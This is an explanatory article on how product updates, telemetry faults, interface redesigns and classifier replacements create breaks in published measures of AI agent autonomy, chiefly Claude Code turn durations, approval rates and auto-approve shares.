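# Breaks in AI agent autonomy time series caused by product and model changes

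## What an autonomy series measures and what counts as a break

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages. Companies that sell agents have begun to publish figures on how independently they work, such as how long an agent runs before it stops, or how often people let it act without checking each step. An autonomy series is one such measurement repeated for one product by day or by week. A rising series may well mean that people are handing more work to agents, as readers tend to assume. But a new release, a repaired log, a different price or a replacement model can also make the figures jump or change trend while users delegate exactly as before. A break is a point after which a series is no longer comparable with its earlier values, because either the company's way of measuring or the product has changed.

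Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks it to fix a test that fails in leap years. The agent reads some files and rewrites a few lines. Before running the test, it shows a permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve or reject the action. The developer approves. The test fails again, the agent tries another fix, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has finished. All of this is one turn, which lasts from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The developer then asks for a change log entry, which the agent writes in a second turn, and closes the program. The two turns make up one session.

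### The usual measures

Turn duration is the clock time that one turn takes. Most turns are short and a few are very long, so analysts report percentiles instead of an average, which would be misleading. Half of all turns are shorter than the median. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so it reflects the most ambitious or most badly stuck uses of the product rather than ordinary use.

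Clock time includes time spent waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of a phone app, and found that the model was working for only 26% of it. The rest went to tool calls, such as tests and builds, and to idle time between turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports similar waits in a larger sample of Claude Code logs, from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. Among the longest runs, one agent spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. A faster build server would have shortened the three-hour wait without changing how much work people delegated.

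The other common measures concern supervision. The auto-approve share is the share of sessions in which the agent acts without a person approving each action. The interruption rate is the share of turns the user cuts short. The approval rate is the share of permission prompts users approve.

The approval rate excludes users who have switched permission prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%, and also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. If the most trusting of the users who still see prompts turned them off, the approval rate would probably fall while delegation rose. Approving a request also doesn't prove trust. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many people approve the requests by reflex.

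### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The main public autonomy series comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sources of data. The first is traffic from the public API, the interface through which other firms build on Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests there into sessions, so the researchers studied single actions. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where they could follow a session from start to finish. The turn figures all come from interactive Claude Code sessions, so they mostly describe programmers at a keyboard.

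The study's chart plots the 99.9th percentile of turn duration as a seven-day rolling average, which rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed around 45 seconds, ranging from 40 to 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady, so the increase happened in roughly the longest one percent of turns. Anthropic finds the flat median unsurprising in a fast-growing product, since new users are inexperienced and give the agent less latitude.

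Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, giving some reasons that turns might get shorter and others that they might get longer. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner. Subagents, which are helper agents that work at the same time, also shorten large jobs. But users attempt harder tasks, which lengthens turns. Fast Mode, a product option, makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times as fast, so a forty-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take sixteen minutes, even though the user delegated the same work. The chart shows the net effect of these changes.

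The curve fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic offered two explanations. The first is that the Claude Code user base doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in a more varied population of sessions. The second is that people may have gone back from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks after the holidays. Anthropic thought the most likely cause was a combination of the two with factors it had not identified.

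Jellyfish's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much new users could lower the 99.9th percentile. Suppose newcomers double the number of turns and make only short ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns is then the longest 0.2% of the old users' turns, so the reported figure falls to what used to be the 99.8th percentile. In Jellyfish's data, the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94, so turns ten times as rare are about three and a half times as long. If Anthropic's tail is equally steep, this shift alone would lower the figure from 45 minutes to about 31. The real dip looks much smaller, since the February post elsewhere gives the percentile as about 42 minutes. The number of turns may not have doubled along with the number of users, and some newcomers surely ran long turns. Even so, the influx alone could account for the dip.

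If holiday hobby projects lengthened turns in late December, then the early January peak was partly seasonal, and the headline comparison is between an ordinary autumn week and a holiday high.

The study's one supervision figure over time covers only Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The main figures for Claude Code users as a whole compare them by experience instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, interruptions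 and autonomy can rise together, and the interruption rate is not an inverse measure of autonomy.

Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend the analysis, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any later values of the turn-duration series. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which would have been enough to extend the series by two months, but its main results use other measures. It reports that a typical session has about four turns, that the agent takes around ten actions per user prompt, and that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic presents these measures as complements to the February ones, and notes that non-interactive use, which the report leaves out, is a substantial share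 of activity.

Later in the year, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August interactive agents inside the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Any of these measures could become a new series, but none continues the one that stood at 45 minutes in January.

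Jellyfish's figure of 94 minutes, from spring 2026, cannot be added to Anthropic's series to show that the longest turns had doubled again, because the two sources define a turn differently. Jellyfish builds a turn from the minutes in which the command-line program was active between two human inputs, and its formula adds one minute to the difference between end and start. No turn can therefore be shorter than one minute, so its median of one minute is the lowest value the method can return. Its logs also come from a particular set of companies, whereas Anthropic counted every interactive user.

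### Breaks and their shapes

A simple model separates the parts of a series:

y(t) = trend(t) + Σ bₖ(t) + noise(t)

Here y(t) is the published value on day t or, for durations, usually its logarithm, because durations tend to grow proportionally. The trend is the path the series would have followed if the product and the measurement had stayed fixed. Each bₖ(t) is the effect of one break and is zero before that break's date. The noise is day-to-day scatter.

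In this scheme, new users and holidays count as trend or noise, since neither changes the product or how the company measures it. By Anthropic's explanation, then, the January dip is not a break. The end of the same chart may contain one, because the newsletter Latent Space describes a dip as the user base doubled and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6, which is a product change. Both kinds of movement can occur within a few weeks and look alike on the chart.

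Break effects have three basic shapes. In the table, T is the date of the break, δ is the full size of its effect, R is the number of days the effect takes to reach that size, and β is a change in daily growth.

| Shape | Effect from date T onward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | δ at once, and it stays | A logging fix that applies to every record from one day to the next |
| Ramp | δ × (t − T)/R for the first R days, then δ | A new client version that users install over several weeks |
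| Slope change | β × (t − T), growing without limit | A feature for long tasks that people use more each week |

One product or model change can produce two shapes, such as a small step on the release date and faster growth afterwards. A slope change rarely lasts, because every feature eventually runs out of new adopters. In a few weeks of data, a slope change looks the same as the early part of a long ramp.

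The February figures rose from 25 to 45 minutes in about fourteen weeks, or roughly 4% a week. A level shift that cut the longest turns by a fifth would cancel about five weeks of that growth, and a reader unaware of the change might report that autonomy had stalled since the previous month.

Smoothing also changes the shape of a break. In a trailing seven-day average, a level shift shows a seventh of its size on the first day, two sevenths on the second, and its full size on the seventh, so a sudden step in the raw data appears as a short ramp. This matters for the Anthropic chart because the company takes its smooth climb across model releases as a sign that model capability alone did not drive the increase.

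The equation alone doesn't determine what belongs to the trend. Anthropic says Claude Code's efficiency improves daily. Each improvement is in principle a tiny break, but a hundred in a row look just like growth. An analyst may be able to separate out large changes with known dates, but the small, continuous ones stay in the trend, so it always reflects some product development as well as user behavior.

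### Three questions for one series

Whether a break needs correcting depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about accidents wants to know how much agents do without a person approving it. Someone studying trust wants to know how much users choose to delegate, and someone following technical progress wants to know how far the model can work alone. People use the same chart to answer all three questions, but one answer can change while the others stay the same.

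Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how much an agent does without its user even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. Usage data support this. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates the autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's chat and office products. Part of that gap could come from the stronger models that Claude Code users tend to pick, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model lines. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

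Turn duration is a poor measure of how far a model can work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code ran for about 42 minutes. Anthropic sees this as a sign that users give models less latitude than they could handle, though it concedes that the numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need for tasks that the model does in a test, with no interruptions and nothing at stake, whereas the 42 minutes are elapsed time in real use. METR's estimates have since risen to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

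Suppose a logging fault in a new client version leaves the end of a turn unrecorded when the user shuts the laptop, so some turns appear to run all night. The 99.9th percentile rises sharply, even though agents did no more unsupervised work, users delegated no more, and the model did not change. The jump is an error whichever of the three questions the reader is asking, and analysts should repair the records or remove the jump.

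A new default is harder to classify. Suppose a product has 10,000 sessions a week, and 3,000 of them run without a person approving each action. The company then makes this the default, and half of the other 7,000 sessions start running this way. The share of sessions without human approval rises from 30% to 65% in a week. Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when auto mode, in which an automatic classifier decides whether each action may run, became the default for most Claude Code plans.

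For the person worried about accidents, all 35 points are real. Thousands of sessions now go ahead without anyone approving the individual steps, and a correction that removed the jump would hide the very thing this reader is looking for. (A classifier may be checking the actions, which bears on how dangerous they are but does not put a person back in the loop.)

For someone studying trust, the 35 points are mostly distortion. Those users left a default setting alone, and some may not have noticed it. Leaving it alone is weak evidence of consent, far weaker than switching it on. The old default caused distortion in the opposite direction. Anthropic points out that Claude Code then required manual approval unless the user changed the setting, so part of the climb from 20% to over 40% with experience may come from users finally setting a preference they already had.

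Turns may well get longer under the new default because fewer prompts interrupt them. A careless reader could mistake that for a gain in ability, but the change in default is not evidence of how far the model can work alone. A company that publishes only a corrected series therefore serves readers tracking ability but not those measuring unsupervised work, who need the uncorrected series.

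## When logging or classification changes

When a developer presses Yes at a permission prompt, the agent program sends a short record of the action, called an event, to a server, which stores it. An analyst's query later filters out records that don't belong in the series, a rule or a model sorts the rest into categories, and a last step counts them to produce the published percentage. A change at any of these steps can move the percentage even if developers behave exactly as before.

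Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents its telemetry (the data a program reports about its own use) in detail. Companies can have the program send its events to their own servers. *Monitoring*, Anthropic's reference page for these events, says that Anthropic collects its own operational telemetry separately. A fault in the exported events therefore distorts the figures of companies that measure their own developers, but may not affect the figures Anthropic publishes.

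### Emitting the event

When the agent wants to use a tool, Claude Code logs an event called `tool_decision`, which records whether the agent got permission and where the decision came from. If the developer allows file edits for the rest of the session, Claude Code labels that choice as a human decision. It labels later edits under the same permission `config`, which covers everything decided without a prompt. An interactive session can easily consist of one human decision followed by many automatic ones.

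In 1,000 such sessions with eleven decisions each, people make 1,000 of the 11,000 decisions, so the human share is 9.1%. If the program loses half of those first events, the analyst sees 500 human decisions out of 10,500, or 4.8%. The share nearly halves even though fewer than one event in twenty is missing, because every missing event was a human decision. When the developers fix the fault, the share returns to 9.1%, and on a chart it looks as if autonomy has fallen because people took back control from their agents.

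Claude Code had a fault of this kind. It silently discarded any events it emitted before telemetry had finished starting, including prompts, model requests and tool results as well as decisions. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists a fix released on 2 June 2026. In ordinary interactive use, the real loss was probably much smaller than the illustrative one half, because telemetry has time to start while the developer types. Sessions that begin with a prompt already written were more likely to lose events. Random losses would have been less harmful. If half of all 11,000 decisions disappeared at random, the human share would stay at about 9.1%, though any plain count would halve.

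Missing events can also bias the figure the other way. A user of version 2.1.42 found that non-interactive runs, in which a script starts the agent, emitted no `tool_decision` events, while interactive sessions with the same settings did. Anthropic now describes how the event works in non-interactive runs, so the gap has presumably closed. If fixing the logging had added 500 runs with ten automatic decisions each to the 1,000 sessions above, the human share would have dropped from 9.1% to 6.25%, which would have looked like a rise in autonomy.

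Even when every event is logged, interactive and non-interactive sessions label the same kind of approval differently. After a user chooses "don't ask again" for an action, later matching calls are labeled as automatic in an interactive session but as human decisions in a non-interactive run. Ten calls under one saved rule can therefore count as ten human decisions in a script but at most one in an interactive session. If a company's developers move work into scripts, the share of calls labeled as human decisions could rise even though people are making fewer decisions.

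### Sending and storing it

From version 2.1.191 until a fix in 2.1.212, Claude Code sent some exports without declaring their length in advance, and Azure Monitor, a Microsoft monitoring service, and some other servers rejected them. A company that relied on one of these servers would have seen its charts go blank. The fault is harder to spot in data pooled from many companies, because the pooled figure only shifts toward that of the companies still reporting. If two equally large groups have human shares of 5% and 20%, the pooled share is 12.5%, and it falls to 5% when the second group drops out.

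A setting can have the same effect. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.105 of 13 April fixed a fault in the option that turns off nonessential network traffic. Before the fix, setting the option for one project permanently turned off usage metrics for every project on the machine. People who use this option may well do confidential work and supervise their agents closely, in which case losing their data made agents look more autonomous than they were across all users. That is a guess, and the bias could run the other way. It is unclear whether the update restored metrics on machines that had already lost them.

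Storage faults matter most for figures computed from transcripts, the full session records that Claude Code saves on the user's machine. Before version 2.1.97, released on 8 April, Claude Code did not save messages that users typed while the agent was working, many of which were presumably corrections. Counts of human interventions would therefore have been too low, and would have risen as users installed the fix. In June, Anthropic (2026) fixed another fault that had left sessions started from VS Code's built-in terminal without transcripts. Because this fault removed whole sessions, it would have shifted averages only to the extent that people who work in VS Code use agents differently from other users.

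### Filtering

A query can leave out records that belong in the series. Sessions in the desktop app's Code tab report a different product name from terminal sessions, so a filter on the original name misses them. Anthropic advises analysts to add the new name to the filter. Otherwise, developers gradually drop out of the series as they move to the desktop app. If those who move are the ones who delegate most, measured autonomy falls as they switch.

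A query can also include records that don't belong. In May 2026 Anthropic added a screen that lists all of a user's sessions, and Claude Code's session counter counts each launch of that screen as a session. These launches have their own label so that analysts can exclude them. If an analyst has 1,000 real sessions with 4,400 human interventions but forgets to exclude 100 launches of the screen, the result is 4.0 interventions per session instead of 4.4, an apparent 9% decline in supervision.

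Renaming a tool causes a similar problem. The tool that starts a subagent is now called Agent, and Anthropic lists Task as its legacy name. A query that searches only for Task will find fewer subagents as users update, and eventually none, which someone will notice. The error is harder to notice in a query that adds up several tools, including Task, because only part of the total is lost and the result looks like an ordinary decline.

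### Labeling and counting

Claude Code's own labels also change meaning. A permission request sometimes fails for technical reasons, such as when the connection closes while it is pending. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded these failures as refusals by the user, and it now records them under `config`. Suppose a log shows 1,000 user decisions, including 40 refusals, ten of which were really technical failures. After the update, the same events would give a refusal rate of 3% instead of 4%, and this drop is easy to misread as growing trust in the agent.

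Anthropic also redefines what its counters include. The table lists changes between April and November 2026 that would change a figure even if behavior stayed the same. Hooks are small programs that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points, such as a check after every command. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Change | When | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| In non-interactive runs, the record of a turn now ends with that turn | Version 2.1.98, 9 April | Recorded turns probably get shorter and more numerous |
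| The event for using a skill (a set of packaged instructions) now also covers skills that users call by typing a command | 1 May | Skill use rises, though agents show no more initiative |
| The pull request counter includes requests that the agent opens through MCP tools | 6 May | Pull requests rise |
| Streams that report usage several times no longer inflate the totals | Version 2.1.214 | Tokens and cost fall for affected users |
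| Requests carry an MCP server's name only if they use its results | Version 2.1.222 | Activity attributed to MCP falls |
| In non-interactive runs, hook totals after shell commands leave out two built-in hooks | 9 November | Recorded hooks per command fall |

The hook change could mislead someone who uses hook counts as a sign of automated oversight. If each command used to trigger the two built-in hooks and one of the company's own, the recorded count falls from three to one, although the company's check still runs every time. Anthropic explicitly warns that dashboards that add up the MCP attribute "show a step down after you upgrade". This kind of notice is useful to analysts because it gives the version, cause and direction of the break.

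### Why a fix takes weeks to appear

A change in how a company's own server counts events produces a level shift. Most of the changes above are in the client, the program on the user's machine, so they take effect only when the user installs the new version.

If a quarter of sessions move to the fixed version each week in the example with the lost approvals, the human share rises from 4.8% at the release to 5.9%, 7.0%, 8.0% and 9.1% over the next four weeks. This gradual rise looks much more like a change in people's habits than a sudden jump would, even though the repair caused it. The release date marks only the start of the rise, when the effect is still too small to see.

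Real updates are less regular. Claude Code updates itself on many machines, but some installations can't, and in May Anthropic added a notice for those users. People who installed it through the package managers Homebrew or WinGet have to turn on automatic upgrades. Since June, administrators can set a required range of versions, and the program won't start if its version is outside that range. A cautious company can therefore keep all its developers on an old release and then move them together. A few machines may never update, which leaves the ramp slightly short of its full height.

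Ramps from different releases also overlap. Anthropic released fourteen versions between 7 and 18 April 2026, including several of the fixes described here. An analyst can separate the ramps by grouping sessions by client version as well as date, but only if every record includes the version. Claude Code leaves the version off individual metrics by default because each extra label adds to storage costs. It does include its version in the general description sent with each export, but for sessions in the desktop app's Code tab, that number is the desktop app's version.

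### Replacing the model that labels sessions

Logged events don't record some things about a session, such as how much judgment the user left to the agent. To measure these, a company can have a language model read each session and label it, say, as delegated or closely supervised. If the company changes the model or its instructions, some sessions will get different labels than they would have before, so the series can change on the day of the switch even if users behave the same way.

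Two error rates describe such a classifier. Let p be the true share of delegated sessions, s the fraction of delegated sessions that the classifier recognizes, and f the fraction of supervised sessions that it wrongly labels as delegated. Then

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the old model has s = 0.80 and f = 0.10, and the new one improves on both, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. If 60% of sessions are truly delegated, the old model classifies 52% as delegated and the new one 59%. The series rises by seven points because the measurement improved.

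If only 25% of sessions are delegated, both models give a reported share of 27.5%, so a company that compared them at that moment would miss the switch's effect on the trend. The reported share moves by s − f points for each point of real change, or 0.7 points with the old model and 0.9 with the new one. A real rise of ten points therefore appears as seven points before the switch and nine after it. Replacing the classifier can change the slope of a series without shifting its level, and adding or subtracting a constant will not correct the change in slope.

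A classifier's labels can also change when its model stays the same but its input changes. In March 2026, version 2.1.85 of Claude Code stopped including tool call details, such as the exact commands, in result events unless the customer requests them. A classifier that judged risk from those commands would have lost that input as users updated. In June, Anthropic added an event with the text of the agent's replies, and companies that already logged prompts started to receive it unless they opted out. If their classifier reads all the text in the log, its input now includes the agent's replies as well as the user's prompts.

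A related case is auto mode's permission classifier, which Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 5 by default in July. Replacing the model that blocks actions changes the product, because the new model may allow actions that the old one blocked. It also affects measurement if a company publishes the share of actions blocked. That share could fall because agents attempted fewer risky actions or because the classifier became more lenient, and readers can't tell which from the share alone.

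### Recomputing old values

If a company has kept its raw events, it can apply its current rules to old records, which removes some breaks completely. For example, a query that treats Task and Agent as one tool fixes the break caused by the renaming across the whole history. Even lost events may be partly recoverable. Claude Code emits a separate event when a tool finishes, and that event also records where the approval came from. If telemetry started while the tool was running, the log lacks the decision but includes the result, so the analyst can count approvals from results instead. Refusals from that period can't be recovered, because refused calls never produce a result.

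Analysts can estimate the size of the break caused by relabeling failed permission requests, but they cannot recompute the series under either the old or the new definition. The old records group these failures with real refusals by users, while the new ones group them with decisions made by rules and settings. Anthropic notes that the event does not indicate which of these applied.

When a classifier is replaced, the best remedy is to run the new model on old sessions. Both models then label the same sessions, so any difference comes from the models and not from users' behavior. A sample is enough. If the two models give shares of 52% and 59% on the same 2,000 sessions, and their labels differ in about 15% of cases, the seven-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With a separate sample of 2,000 for each model, the margin would be about 3.1 points. The sample should span several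 months because the gap depends on the true share. This comparison shows only how the models differ, so human reviewers need to label the same sessions to determine which model is right.

Relabeling old sessions requires their text, which often isn't available. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that replaces its classifier in July without preparing can relabel June at best. Before version 2.1.101, in one configuration, the cleanup ignored longer retention settings and still deleted anything older than 30 days. Exported events last as long as the company keeps them, but by default they include a prompt's length and not its content. The company can use them to recount approvals from years ago, but not to judge how much latitude a user gave the agent. Customers can choose to log complete requests, which include the whole conversation history, but storing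 all of that indefinitely just to maintain a trend line would be hard to justify.

Deletion also changes whose sessions remain, so a recomputed value for March can differ from the published one both because the classifier is new and because some users have since removed their data. Running the old classifier again on the remaining sessions separates the two effects. If the result was originally 52% and is now 50%, the missing sessions account for two points. This requires the old model, so a company should do it before the model's provider retires it. Keeping a small random sample of sessions from users who have agreed to longer storage would make such checks possible for years, although those users may delegate somewhat differently from others.

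## When the interface changes what counts as a turn or a prompt

An agent's interface determines when a turn ends and when the user has to approve something. A redesign can therefore change turn duration and the approval rate even when people give the agent the same jobs and make the same decisions. Repairing the log doesn't fix this, because the log correctly shows that turns got shorter or prompts disappeared.

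### Subagents in the background

Claude Code often gives part of a job to a subagent. The main agent used to wait for the subagent, so the turn lasted until the subagent had finished and the main agent had dealt with the result. Since version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, subagents run in the background by default. According to that week's release notes, Claude now keeps working while subagents run and picks up their results later (Anthropic, 2026). If Claude has nothing else to do, it can end its turn, and a new turn starts when it is notified that a subagent has finished.

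Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to rewrite two sets of tests. Claude plans for 6 minutes, a subagent spends 22 minutes on the first set, and Claude reviews the result for 4 minutes. A second subagent then spends 24 minutes on the other set, and Claude finishes with 4 minutes of checks. If Claude waits for its subagents, the job is one 60-minute turn. If the subagents run in the background, the job is three turns of 6, 4 and 4 minutes, with 46 minutes of subagent work between them. Claude could also start both subagents at once and finish in 36 minutes.

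| Measure, in minutes | Claude waits | Background, one at a time | Background, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 60 | 6, 4, 4 | 6, 8 |
| Time from request to final result | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Total agent working time | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If background work broke up half of all long turns, the 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to about 31, by the same estimate used for the influx of new users. The median would hardly change because long turns are so rare. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that people had stopped trusting agents with big jobs.

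The size of the break also depends on how a company defines a turn. Anthropic ends a turn when Claude stops, which could mean when the main conversation goes quiet or only when the last subagent finishes. The February chart ends before the change, but anyone extending it would have to choose between these definitions. Jellyfish Research ends a turn at the next human input, so the hour-long job counts as one turn if the developer types nothing. But background work leaves the developer free to type, and an unrelated question after 20 minutes would split the job into turns of 20 and 40 minutes.

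The break has no single date. Anthropic notes that it was already rolling out background subagents gradually before 1 July, but the changelog doesn't give the rollout's start date. Until 25 June, the message confirming to Claude that a background subagent had started included an instruction to end the response. After that, Claude carried on with other tasks, which probably lengthened turns for people who already had background subagents. Days later, the new default shortened turns for others.

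Jobs where each step needs the previous result may have changed later. In July, Claude could still run a subagent in the foreground if it needed the result to continue. By 16 October, the terminal program always ran the main conversation's subagents in the background, and Anthropic made the desktop app and the VS Code extension do the same. An analyst who looks for a break only around 1 July would miss any later change in these jobs.

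### Long tool calls

Since 17 July, Claude Code has also moved MCP tool calls to the background if they take more than two minutes. Suppose Claude works for a minute, starts a 20-minute deployment through an MCP server, and then works for another minute. Before the change, this was one 22-minute turn. Afterward, it became a 3-minute turn and a 1-minute turn, provided Claude had nothing else to do during the deployment. Since 6 November, the terminal program has sent calls to the background immediately if the server runs them as a "task". If the deployment is one of these, the job becomes two 1-minute turns.

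The user delegated the same deployment each time, but the shorter figures are arguably better because 20 of the 22 minutes were spent waiting. Scaling the new values up to match the old ones would add that wait back in. In the test-rewriting job, however, agents were working during the 46 minutes that were no longer counted.

In another November change, Claude Code began moving a background subagent's shell command to the background if it runs for more than three minutes. This is meant to keep the prompt cache, which makes repeated requests cheaper, from expiring. It shouldn't alter turns in the main conversation, but it could alter a series that times subagents.

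### Questions, replies and interruptions

A question to the user ends a turn, so turn duration also depends on how readily Claude asks. Anthropic's February study found that when Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches. On 28 May the company limited Claude's multiple-choice questions to decisions Claude cannot make itself. Two 10-minute turns separated by an unnecessary question would now be one 20-minute turn. In this case the agent does make more decisions alone, although the user may not have intended that.

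Some interface changes add short turns. Users can run a shell command themselves by typing an exclamation mark in front of it, and since 22 June Claude has responded to the output automatically. If these responses added 10% more turns, all short, a 99.9th percentile turn duration of 45 minutes would drop to about 43.

The interruption rate probably has its own break in September. On 17 September, Anthropic added a key that interrupts the current turn and sends any waiting messages. On 23 September, it changed the key to move running tools to the background instead of canceling the turn. Pressing the key for the same reason was therefore an interruption before the change but probably not afterward. Since 30 September, the Stop button in VS Code has ended only the current turn while background agents keep running, so an interruption there no longer means that all work has stopped.

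### Working time per request

Total agent working time per request avoids most of these problems. It adds up the time the main agent and all its subagents spend on one request, however many turns that takes. In the test-rewriting job, it is 60 minutes in every version, whereas the time to the final result falls to 36 minutes when the subagents run in parallel.

To compute the total, an analyst has to know which activity belongs to which user prompt. On 25 September Anthropic added an optional label for companies that route their model requests through a gateway, which is either their own server or a supplier's. The label lets the gateway group all the requests that serve one user prompt. It covers only calls to the model, so the analyst needs another source for the time that tests and builds take on the developer's machine.

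Total working time also has breaks. On 10 June, Anthropic let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. It turned this off by default on 21 July and allowed three levels again on 24 July. If the extra subagents repeat each other's work, total working time rises even though the user asked for nothing more. A faster model can also cause a break by lowering the total.

### Prompts that no longer appear

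According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes exceptions for tools that only read or search and for actions that match a rule the user has saved. The approval rate covers only the remaining actions, so it can change whenever the set of exempt actions grows or shrinks.

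In April 2026, Anthropic let the agent run more commands without asking for permission. Version 2.1.111, released on April 16, removed the prompt for read-only shell commands that contain wildcards, such as one that lists every file of a certain type, and for commands that begin by moving to the project folder. A release the next day removed it for Git commands preceded by a move to the folder the agent is already in.

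Suppose users saw 1,000 prompts a week before such a change and approved 930 of them, or 93%, including all 400 prompts for harmless commands. Once those 400 disappear, users approve 530 of the remaining 600, or 88%. The five-point drop looks like a loss of trust even though users are making the same decisions as before on the remaining prompts.

Dividing refusals by actions instead of prompts avoids the false signal, since there are 70 refusals per 1,000 actions both before and after the interface change. The number of prompts per action is also worth publishing, because its 40% fall means agents are doing more without a person's approval. This change is minor if the commands can only read files.

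Removing a prompt also lengthens or shortens measured turns, depending on how the company times them. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes, with a prompt halfway through that the user takes 10 minutes to answer. If turn duration includes the wait, removing the prompt shortens the turn from 40 minutes to 30. If every prompt ends a turn, removing this one turns two 15-minute turns into a single 30-minute turn.

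Users can also suppress prompts by saving allow-rules, which approve all later actions of a given kind. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had created such a rule for shell commands in June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. One rule of this kind can remove a large share of a user's prompts. People presumably save rules for commands they always approve, so the rules remove approvals from the rate but not refusals.

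Anthropic has made these rules easier to create and longer lasting. The release of 16 April included a tool that searches past sessions for common read-only commands and proposes rules for them. Since 15 July, Claude Code has saved "always allow" answers for a whole repository. A developer with five working copies of a project (Git worktrees) now approves a command once, where before they may have approved it five times.

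Some changes add prompts. On 22 June Anthropic began to show users the permission requests of background subagents, which Claude Code had previously refused automatically. If there were 50 such requests on top of the 1,000 prompts above, an approval rate that counted the automatic refusals would have been 89% before the change, and would rise to 93% if users then approved 48 of the 50. In July Anthropic also added prompts for some commands sent to Docker, which runs software in isolated containers.

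### The 93% and 97% approval rates

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These figures do not establish that refusals fell by more than half in under five months, because Anthropic did not specify in either post which weeks, users or client versions the figure covers.

The posts also don't say whether the figures are averaged over prompts or over users. If one person approves all of 900 prompts and another approves 70 of 100, the approval rate is 97% averaged over prompts and 85% averaged over users.

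Even if both figures used the same definition, several things could have moved them.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on the rate | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code asks about fewer harmless commands | Down | Approval rates for each type of command |
| Users save more allow-rules | Down | Prompts per action before and after a user saves a rule |
| Users leave for modes with few or no prompts | Down if the most trusting leave, up if the most cautious do | The rate among people who approved manually in both periods |
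| The company counts refusals differently | Either | Both counting rules applied to the same records |
| People approve more readily | Up | The same users' decisions on the same types of command over time |

Fewer prompt types and more saved rules should both have lowered the approval rate between March and August. A four-point rise would therefore imply an even larger rise in people's willingness to approve, but only if the two definitions match and nothing else pushed the rate up. Newer models may propose fewer commands that people would want to refuse. Agents may also run more routine commands per job, although raising the rate from 93% to 97% this way would take about 1,330 additional prompts, all approved, for every 1,000 original prompts.

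A change in counting could explain part of the difference. Version 2.1.216, which stopped counting failed permission requests as refusals, came out between the two figures. If a quarter of the refusals were such failures, removing them would raise the approval rate from 93% to 94.7%, which would close less than half of the gap. It is also unclear whether Anthropic computes its published rates from these events.

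There is some evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use. Still, the decline suggests that longer sessions alone could raise the approval rate, because more prompts would reach people who had already clicked through dozens. The decline can't show whether users in August were more trusting than users in March.

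The most useful comparison would cover the same types of command before and after the change. In the earlier example, users approved all 400 harmless commands and 88% of the other 600. Suppose that after the interface stops prompting for harmless commands, users become more willing to approve the rest and approve 91% of them. The overall approval rate falls from 93% to 91%, even though the rate for the commands that still prompt rises from 88% to 91%.

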